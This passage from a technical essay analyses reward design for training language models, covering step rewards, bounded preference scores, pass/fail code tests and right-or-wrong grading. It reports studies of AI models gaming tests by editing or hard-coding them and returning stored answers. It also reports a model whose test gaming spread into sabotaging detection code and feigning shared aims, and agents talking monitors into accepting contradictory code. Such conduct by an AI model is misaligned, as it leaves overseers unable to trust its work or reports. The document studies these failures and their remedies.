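More familiar remedies did worse than Clip in an artificial test. Gao and colleagues padded a solution with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step or a repeated last sentence, and compared its reward with the original's. Subtracting a fixed length penalty could still give the padded version a higher reward with each kind of padding. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough. With Clip, the reward kept falling as the repetition grew.

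### When every step can only lose reward

Clip's formula can favor solutions with fewer steps. Adding a constant to every output's score changes nothing, but Clip subtracts η from the score of every step, and the policy determines how many steps there are. A good step gets zero reward and a doubtful one gets a negative reward, so a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose reward.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 and a step loses ℓ on average. Writing K more steps raises the chance of a correct answer from p to q. The extra steps pay only if

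5(q − p) > K · ℓ

On an easy problem, most steps clear the threshold. If ℓ is 0.004, ten more steps reduce the reward by 0.04, and they need to raise the chance of success by only 0.8 percentage points to make up for it. On a hard problem, steps get lower scores. If ℓ is 0.07, forty more steps reduce the reward by 2.8 and must raise the chance of success by more than 56 points. Even if they raised it from 5% to 50%, the model would get more reward by guessing. As with the length limits, the penalty is largest on the problems that need the most reasoning.

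In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues described this kind of early ending in agents that receive a penalty at every step and can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

The accuracy that Gao and colleagues report for Clip shows no sign of the model ending solutions early, though they plotted the number of steps only for other rewards. The large reward for a correct answer may have protected their model. Lowering that reward or training on problems with much longer solutions would weaken this protection.

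A model can also merge steps, which reduces their number without shortening the text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests rewarding each step with log q, where q is the estimated probability that the step is correct. This reward is never above zero, so, like Clip, it tends to favor fewer steps. Four steps with q = 0.9 earn a total reward of −0.42. If the model merges them into one step and the scorer gives it q = 0.8, the reward is −0.22. An accurate scorer would give the merged step about 0.66, the chance that all four parts are correct, and merging would gain nothing. The exploit therefore depends on a scorer that overrates long steps.

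Researchers have seen models start writing answers with very few steps, though not under Clip itself. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write one enormous step. This happened because the algorithm subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of other answers, once for every step. If the baseline is 0.2 and two answers each earn a total of 1 from their steps, a two-step answer ends up with 0.6 and a five-step answer with 0. In another run, the model wrote meaningless text instead of solution steps, and the scorer still gave that text high scores.

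*ScalePRM* (2025) reports failures with both too many steps and too few. When the researchers averaged step scores with the reward for the final answer, the number of steps grew, partly because their scorer caught only a few of the mistakes in a long solution. Under another design, which had no penalty related to steps, solutions shrank to a single step. These cases show that a policy will change its number of steps if doing so raises its reward. This work does not test whether Clip's penalties are large enough to cause the same collapse.

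Combining Clip with Delta should reduce the risk, because the rewards from any step onwards then add up to that step's own shortfall, and losses no longer accumulate with the number of steps. Clip also corrects a weakness in Delta. Under Delta alone, writing one more step before the ending returns that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, while finishing returns only the reward for a correct answer. This gives the policy a small incentive to postpone the ending, which Clip eliminates by removing all positive scores.

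### Later work on step rewards

*Stop Summation* proposes a different remedy, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of its step scores. Adding sound steps then doesn't raise the score, and adding several weak ones lowers it no more than adding the weakest alone. The step rewards still need a suitable weight. When the researchers doubled them for a 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at step 365, even though they also rewarded correct final answers.

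Other designs try to reward only steps that add something. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a step earns reward only if it makes the model more confident in the correct answer than any earlier step did, so repeating a good step earns nothing. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) used a scorer that checked whether each sentence was faithful to a source text, and the model produced accurate but uninformative sentences. The researchers then penalized returning repeatedly to the same earlier sentence, but allowed some repetition because related sentences can each be useful.

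Clay and colleagues describe the same behavior in policies trained with partial credit, which often repeat early steps known to earn that credit. Their scorer flags these loops, and a flagged solution loses 0.3 unless its final answer is exactly right.

Some researchers gave up on step rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing and scoring the reasoning, with three sizes of model and two datasets, and found none that worked. It also reports that a plausible reward for one kind of problem did not suit another. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concludes that step scores are often better than whole-answer scores for choosing among finished solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. This fits the results for Clip and Delta, where bounding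 the scores prevented the damage without adding much accuracy.

### Bounded scores in preference training

Reward models trained on human preferences usually give one score to a whole answer, so a policy cannot get more reward by adding steps. It can still learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Lambert's examples include answers that are more confident and wordy but no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

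Designers have tried several ways of flattening the top of these scores. Let d be an answer's score minus a reference score for the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies a log-sigmoid transformation:

log(1 / (1 + e^(−d)))

Wang and colleagues intend the log-sigmoid to improve low-quality outputs and reduce reward hacking. Fu and colleagues prefer a saturating curve to a hard cap, and use the sigmoid without the logarithm, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The table compares both curves with a hard cap.

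| Reward | d = −4 | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hard cap at 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The log-sigmoid is a smoothed hinge. It differs from the hard cap mainly near the threshold, and it still penalises very poor answers almost in proportion to how poor they are. Improving an answer's score from −4 to −2 gains 1.89 under the log-sigmoid but only 0.10 under the sigmoid. Above the threshold the two are almost the same, since improving from 2 to 4 gains about 0.1 under either. The sigmoid therefore limits the effect of errors at both ends, but it gives a policy that starts with very poor answers little reward for improving them.

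GRPO can undo much of this flattening, just as it amplified the tiny brevity bonus. Suppose four answers to a prompt have d = 4, 4, 6 and 6. Their sigmoid rewards are about 0.982, 0.982, 0.998 and 0.998, but their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as for the raw scores. A hard cap gives all four answers the same reward, so their advantages are zero. If the group also contains a poor answer, the standard deviation is larger and the differences at the top stay small. A smooth bound therefore protects least when the policy is good enough that all its answers score near the top.

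A designer also has to decide where to put the bound. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues set limits at the point where a score stops tracking quality. Finding that point requires a more trustworthy measure of quality than the score. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, also needs such a measure. It limits how strongly a system selects for high scores, without changing the scores themselves. For example, it uses a set of examples with both learned scores and true rewards to choose the best n for best-of-n sampling.

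### The best threshold under a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an optimisation problem. They model it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader sets a reward between 0 and a bound B for each response, to maximise the user's average utility. The follower is the language model, which adopts the KL-regularised optimum for that reward.

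The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that the best reward is a threshold. Every response whose utility is above some level m should get B, and every response below it should get 0. The level differs between prompts, and it equals the average utility of the policy that the reward produces:

m = average of u(y) under the resulting policy

where u(y) is the user's utility from response y.

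The proof asks what happens if the leader slightly raises the reward for one response. Under the KL optimum, this makes the response more likely and takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they already have. Average utility changes at the rate

(1/β) · π(y) · (u(y) − average utility)

where π(y) is the response's current probability. The change is positive if the response is better than average and negative if it is worse. So the leader should keep raising the reward of every better-than-average response until it reaches B, and keep lowering the rest until they reach 0.

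For example, suppose a prompt has four possible responses with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Let B = 2 and β = 1.

| Reward for the four responses | Average utility |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (reference model) | 1.00 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.53 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 (utility capped at 2) | 1.74 |
| 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 (utility rescaled) | 1.74 |
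| 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1.78 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1.88 |

The last reward is the best. Its average utility of 1.88 lies between 1 and 2, so it gives B to exactly the responses that are better than average, as the theorem requires. Rewarding only the best response does worse because the reference model rarely produces that response. The capped utility does worse because it gives some reward to a below-average response.

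With rewards capped at 2, the responses with utilities of 2 and 3 earn the same reward, so they keep their two-to-one ratio from the reference model, as they would under any flat reward. The policy gives the best response only 25% of the time, and the second best 51%. This is consistent with the theorem because changing that ratio would lower the average under the capped reward.

The theorem treats u as the user's true utility, but in practice u is a learned score with the errors described above. Suppose the response that scores 3 is really worth 0. The threshold reward still gives it 2, and the true average utility is 1.12, compared with 0.80 if the raw scores were the reward. The threshold does less harm because it gives the mistaken score a smaller reward, but that reward is still the maximum.

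Wang and colleagues checked how sensitive their method is to such errors. Adding random noise to the scores barely changed the results, but random noise is a mild test because a policy cannot learn to exploit it. A harder test used one reward model to guide the language model and another to judge the answers. The method still did better than the raw scores in all three comparisons. Its lead was only 0.06 in the comparison where the two reward models disagreed most, which was on 40.3% of answer pairs.

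In practice they replace the hard step with a sigmoid centred on the threshold:

B / (1 + e^(−α(u − m)))

α sets how steep the curve is. A hard step can give very different rewards to two responses with almost the same score, and it gives the same reward to many responses that differ. It also magnifies errors in m, which the method estimates, normally from ten sampled responses. In the experiments, a steeper curve always helped when B was small. When B was large, too steep a curve lowered the average reward because it pulled the model too far from its usual behaviour.

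### Caps and thresholds compared

The main comparison used the language model Qwen3-8B and questions from SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit. Wang and colleagues tested each form of reward with ARGS and with controlled decoding, which trains a separate network to predict the final reward for each possible next token. The table gives the average score of the answers.

| Reward used as guidance | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
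|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Plain cap | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Softened threshold at the average of the sampled responses | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Softened threshold at m | 3.37 | 3.40 |

In controlled decoding, the plain cap removed almost all the benefit of guidance, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lost distinctions between good responses and very good ones. But with ARGS, the cap did slightly better than the raw score, so whether it hurts seems to depend on the method. The position of the threshold also mattered. The average of the sampled responses comes from the model before guidance, so it is lower than m, and a threshold there rewards some responses that are worse than the guided model's average.

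The scores in the table come from the same reward model that guided the answers, so they can't show whether the answers scored well because of that model's errors. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence. GPT-4 judged answers from the softened threshold to be at least as good as those from the raw score in 59% to 75% of cases, depending on the setting. These figures count ties as wins, so they overstate the method's advantage.

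All these experiments changed how a fixed language model chose its words, and none trained the model on the thresholded reward. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the method with GRPO but leave that to future work. Training would be a harder test, because over many updates a policy can learn to trigger scorer errors that the original model almost never does.

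## Code that only has to pass its tests

A learned score is a prediction of quality, but a test suite runs a program and checks what it does. If a task has K tests and r is the share of them that a program passes, the usual reward is

R = 1 if r = 1, and 0 otherwise

*Beyond Binary* (2026) describes pass/fail rewards of this kind as mainstream in training models to write code. The threshold is the maximum score, so a program earns the reward only if it passes every test. Programs that pass can still differ in ways the tests don't measure, such as readability, maintainability, security and behaviour on untested inputs, but doing better on these earns nothing extra.

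### Programs that pass and programs that work

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Four tests check that the function accepts 2000 and 2024 as leap years and rejects 1900 and 2023. The table compares four possible programs. The last column shows how many years from 1900 to 2099 each one gets right.

| Program | Tests passed | Pass/fail reward | Share-of-tests reward | Years right, of 200 |
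|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full calendar rule | 4 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Yes for 2000 and 2024, otherwise no | 4 | 1 | 1 | 153 |
| Yes for every fourth year | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 199 |
| Always no | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 151 |

The second program is an example of metric gaming. It earns the full reward but gets 47 leap years wrong, while the third program gets only 1900 wrong and fails.

The reward would neglect the difference between a clear version of the first program and one so tangled that nobody could safely change it, because both get every year right and so earn 1. Training can still make tangled code more common if the reference model's tangled programs tend to pass more often than its clear ones.

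### How often models game their tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming by making honest success impossible. They had a language model alter the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so any program that passes must violate the task description. The altered set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repair jobs in open-source Python projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short contest problems. They instructed models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

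GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong expected result. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code that handled the tested cases separately. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gaming, since models gamed the impossible version of a repair task more often when the original task was easy.

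Contradictory tests are an extreme case. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with test files the agents could read and edit. On the 145 sound problems, the agents hard-coded answers to tests in 0 to 2.1% of cases. On the other nine, whose tests broke the problem's own rules or rejected valid answers, the rate was 22% to 44%. That is only two to four problems per agent, but the difference is large and consistent with *ImpossibleBench*, so gaming seems to be much more common when honest work cannot pass.

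Gabor and colleagues also found a milder behaviour, writing what they call heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did this on 20.7% of the sound problems. The researchers do not count this as reward hacking, because it may be the best an agent can do on a problem it cannot solve. With pass/fail scoring, such a program still gets the full reward if it happens to pass. In tests that also included newer models, they found no clear trend in gaming over time, though it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models.

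*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) refines the method by giving each task five tests, one of which contradicts the specification, and separately recording whether the agent reports the conflict. An agent that fits its code to the faulty test does less harm if it discloses this than if it reports only that the tests passed.

All these studies examine finished models, so they cannot show that a test-based reward taught the behaviour. The closest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers and format. On the same tool-use tasks, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this comparison suggestive. The comparison involves only one family of models, and DeepSeek-V3 had also received instruction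 training that R1-Zero lacked, so the gap may not come from the reward alone.

### Grading the tests does not prevent gaming

Rewarding the share of tests passed removes the threshold, but cheating can still raise a program's share. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 larger jobs, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the specification already required.

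One agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. It produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure favoured versions with a higher visible pass rate, so it selected the program with stored answers. A pass/fail score would have given both versions zero, because neither passed every visible test.

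Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records could not use columns from two joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an agent may have tried to build the complete system and failed. The difference better shows how far a visible score can overstate what a program does.

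*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards in training, with everything else kept the same and no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of unseen problems for which one attempt, or at least one of 16, passed every test. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

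| Model and algorithm | 1 attempt, pass/fail | 1 attempt, graded | 16 attempts, pass/fail | 16 attempts, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the first model and GRPO, the graded reward sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. With 16 attempts, it finished about two points behind the pass/fail reward in every row. Starting with the graded reward and switching to pass/fail a third of the way through training did no better than using pass/fail throughout.

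To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 tasks on which none of the model's 16 attempts passed every test. They had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed only a small repair and those that took a wrong approach, such as brute force or fitting the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks. In 36.5% of these, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, while a sounder program with a logical error passed none. In 57.4% of the 392 tasks, the graded reward made at least one program with a wrong approach more likely and at least one repairable program less likely.

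This is good evidence that partial credit can favour bad programs. It does not settle which reward leads to more gaming, because Li and colleagues measured correctness and did not count gamed solutions in the trained models.

Whether a pass/fail reward encourages more gaming than a graded one seems to depend on whether the tests are sound. Suppose one of five tests is wrong, so a correct program passes four and one written to game the tests passes all five. Gaming then raises the pass/fail reward from 0 to 1 but the graded reward only from 0.8 to 1, which looks like a much weaker incentive.

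GRPO can cancel this difference. If a group has seven honest programs and one gamed one, the gamed program's advantage is +2.65 and each honest program's is −0.38, under either reward. But if four of the honest programs crash and pass nothing, the graded reward gives the three that work an advantage of +0.87, compared with +1.34 for the gamed one. Under pass/fail, those three stay at −0.38, the same as the programs that crash. Pass/fail can therefore train a model to avoid honest work that grading would have reinforced when a test is faulty. If the tests are sound but difficult, however, grading gives partial credit to shortcuts that pass/fail would have rejected.

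Neither reward separates the first two leap-year programs. Both programs pass every test, so the remaining problem is what the suite measures.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests appear to be common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

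In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One suite imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The audit covered tasks that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. This is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the whole benchmark, but it is still higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had suggested for the full set.

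OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

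Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

These benchmarks measure finished models, but training tasks taken from project histories in the same way would probably have similar flaws. Suppose 160 of 1,000 training tasks reject every honest program. A model games 30% of these flawed tasks, and it solves 60% of the other 840 honestly and games none of them. Then 48 of its 552 rewarded programs, or about 9%, are gamed. Removing the flawed tasks would eliminate these 48 rewards.

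Strict tests can also reward models for what they remember. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

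### What maintainers reject

Even sound tests would miss much of what makes code worth keeping. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and to merge it is to accept it into the project.) The changes came from runs of five models on SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

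They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% scored 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed their tests would not have been merged.

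Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes did not properly fix the problem and some broke other code, so the tests had accepted faulty work. Others had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These last cases are the clearest examples of neglect, since the code may work exactly as the tests require.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Models with broadly similar test scores can therefore differ a great deal in qualities the tests don't measure, and those qualities can improve without any change to the tests.

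METR did not train the models, so its results cannot show how much a pass/fail reward contributed. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. In other respects the comparison favoured the agents, because METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model was from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

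### Whether test gaming spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether a model that learns to game tests also learns something more general. The researchers first taught a model about ways to game tests, using either invented documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be gamed.

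The model learned to game the tests, and its behaviour also worsened on unrelated tasks. It cooperated with malicious requests and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations restored good behaviour in conversation, but some bad behaviour remained when the model acted as an agent.

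One remedy was to tell the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. It still gamed them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Since the tests and the reward for passing them had not changed, this suggests that the spread from gaming tests to wider misbehaviour depends on how the model interprets what it is doing.

The main reason for caution is that the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where they worked. The experiment shows that test gaming can spread in a realistic training system, but gives little idea of how often this happens by accident. The exploits were also blatant. Heuristic solutions and features that fail to work together are more common, but they may not have the same effect, because an agent can produce them while honestly trying to do the task.

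Later work supports a narrower kind of spread. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with four training environments that contained deliberate loopholes. Models reused exploits from one environment in others, and these exploits helped them discover new ones. A second model trained on an exploiting model's outputs also cheated more. One of the four environments rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, so this kind of spread does not require a threshold.

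A small amount of gaming may be enough to start the process. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating examples made up only 1% of a model's earlier training data but led to severe gaming during reinforcement learning. If that result generalizes, the 9% in the invented training set above would be a serious problem.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, models almost never gamed the impossible repair tasks, but they also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on the original tasks, though models could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.

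Hidden tests catch some faults much better than others. Suppose the leap-year suite adds ten hidden years, drawn at random from 1900 to 2099. The program that treats only 2000 and 2024 as leap years passes all ten about 7% of the time. The program that treats every fourth year as one passes about 95% of the time, because it is wrong only about 1900.

Gabor and colleagues found much the same with real agents. On sound problems, no hard-coded program passed both the visible and the hidden tests, but three of Claude's heuristic solutions did. Some genuine attempts failed a single hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case, so failing a hidden test doesn't prove gaming either.

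More varied visible tests gave mixed results in *SpecBench*. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task. It grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. They conclude that extra tests help when an agent can build the combined features but had no reason to. When the combinations are too difficult, the extra tests may only give the agent more cases to satisfy one at a time.

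Another approach is to give the model an acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. These changes affect how a finished model behaves. During training, a reward of 0 for flagging a faulty task and 1 for gaming it would still encourage gaming.

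Developers can also remove faulty tasks before training. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates the task description and the tests into formal statements, without showing the tests to the part that reads the description. It then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. This method suits the contradictions in *ImpossibleBench*, but it would probably miss most of the faults OpenAI found. For example, if a description doesn't specify a function's name but the tests require get_annotation, the task is unfair, but a program can still satisfy both. OpenAI needed several engineers per task to find such cases.

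Adding a second reward for reviewed code quality would address neglect more directly, but none of these studies trained a model that way. METR's results suggest that a reward based on a single merge decision would be noisy, because maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Their ratings of progress looked steadier, since they judged about 85% of the human-written changes to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A model might therefore learn more from a graded review than from a second pass/fail decision.

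Human review is also expensive, and a model reviewer can make exploitable mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the gaming on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks. One monitor accepted code that contradicted the task because the agent had said the code preserved compatibility with older versions. If the monitor's verdict were part of the reward, training would make persuasive explanations like this more common.

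Fixed rules for quality are cheaper than reviews, but each one adds another threshold. If no function may exceed 50 lines, for example, a model can cut a long one into arbitrary pieces and make the program harder to follow. A developer can instead keep some reviews out of the reward and use them only to decide whether to release an update, as Wen and colleagues did with the length of search queries. The model then gets no reward for satisfying the reviewers, so their judgements are a more independent check on the code.

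## Answers graded only right or wrong

If a checker gives 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else, the grade doesn't reflect how sure the model was, so a lucky guess gets the same grade as a sound answer. It also doesn't reflect whether the model should have declined to answer, because "I don't know" and a confident falsehood both get 0. The explanation doesn't affect the grade either. When a program fails its tests, by contrast, the results at least show which ones it failed.

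### The incentive to guess

If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p on average by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above 0. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about people's birthdays and knows 600 of the answers. If it declines the other 400, it scores 600. If it guesses a random date for each of them, it gains about one point (400/365 ≈ 1.1) and states about 399 false birthdays, which do not affect its score.

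Now suppose a wrong answer loses k points. Answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table gives the average score for answering. Declining to answer scores 0.

| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
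| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

### Does grading sustain false statements?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the incentive to guess helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after developers have tried to train them not to. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

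Kalai and colleagues make a two-part argument. They first show that the initial training on a large body of text would produce errors even if the text contained none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid this by saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it learned from.

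Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training does not remove these errors. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score that response below a passable answer that contains a falsehood. A model that admits uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses, so developers who compete on these benchmarks have a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

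Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to established benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. For a confidence target t, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is the rule above solved for k. They want the target stated because the right level of caution depends on it, and the best model at one target may not be the best at another.

The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but how much overconfidence it causes is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under both kinds of grading. They reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, whose confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, but that training relied heavily on human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing and adds other causes of overconfidence, including human feedback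 that favours confident answers whether or not they are correct. If these causes matter too, changing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that three grades are too few. A date that is wrong by a day loses as much as one that is wrong by a century, and a model can express doubt without declining to answer, for example by hedging or asking a question. A more serious objection is that a model in training may not respond to an error penalty as a sensible exam candidate would.

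### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

An error penalty asks only whether the model's confidence is above one level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, with every answer. The reward was

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier penalty, which comes from weather forecasting. A confident error, with q = 0.95, scores 0 − 0.95² = −0.90. A cautious error, with q = 0.2, scores 0 − 0.2² = −0.04. Sounding doubtful all the time is no way out, because a correct answer scores almost 1 with q = 0.95 but only 0.36 with q = 0.2.

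If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best stated confidence is p. At q = p, the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer it thinks is most likely to be right.

The reward needs the correctness term C. Without it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honest stated confidence of 30% has an expected reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has a reward of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

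A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can cause the same failure even with the C, because it has no upper limit. In an artificial task with five options and little information, a model trained with this penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On ordinary questions, the penalty did not cause this failure, but the model was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier penalty.

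For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They compared their method with training the model on correctness alone and then asking for its confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

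| Training and test | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier penalty | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
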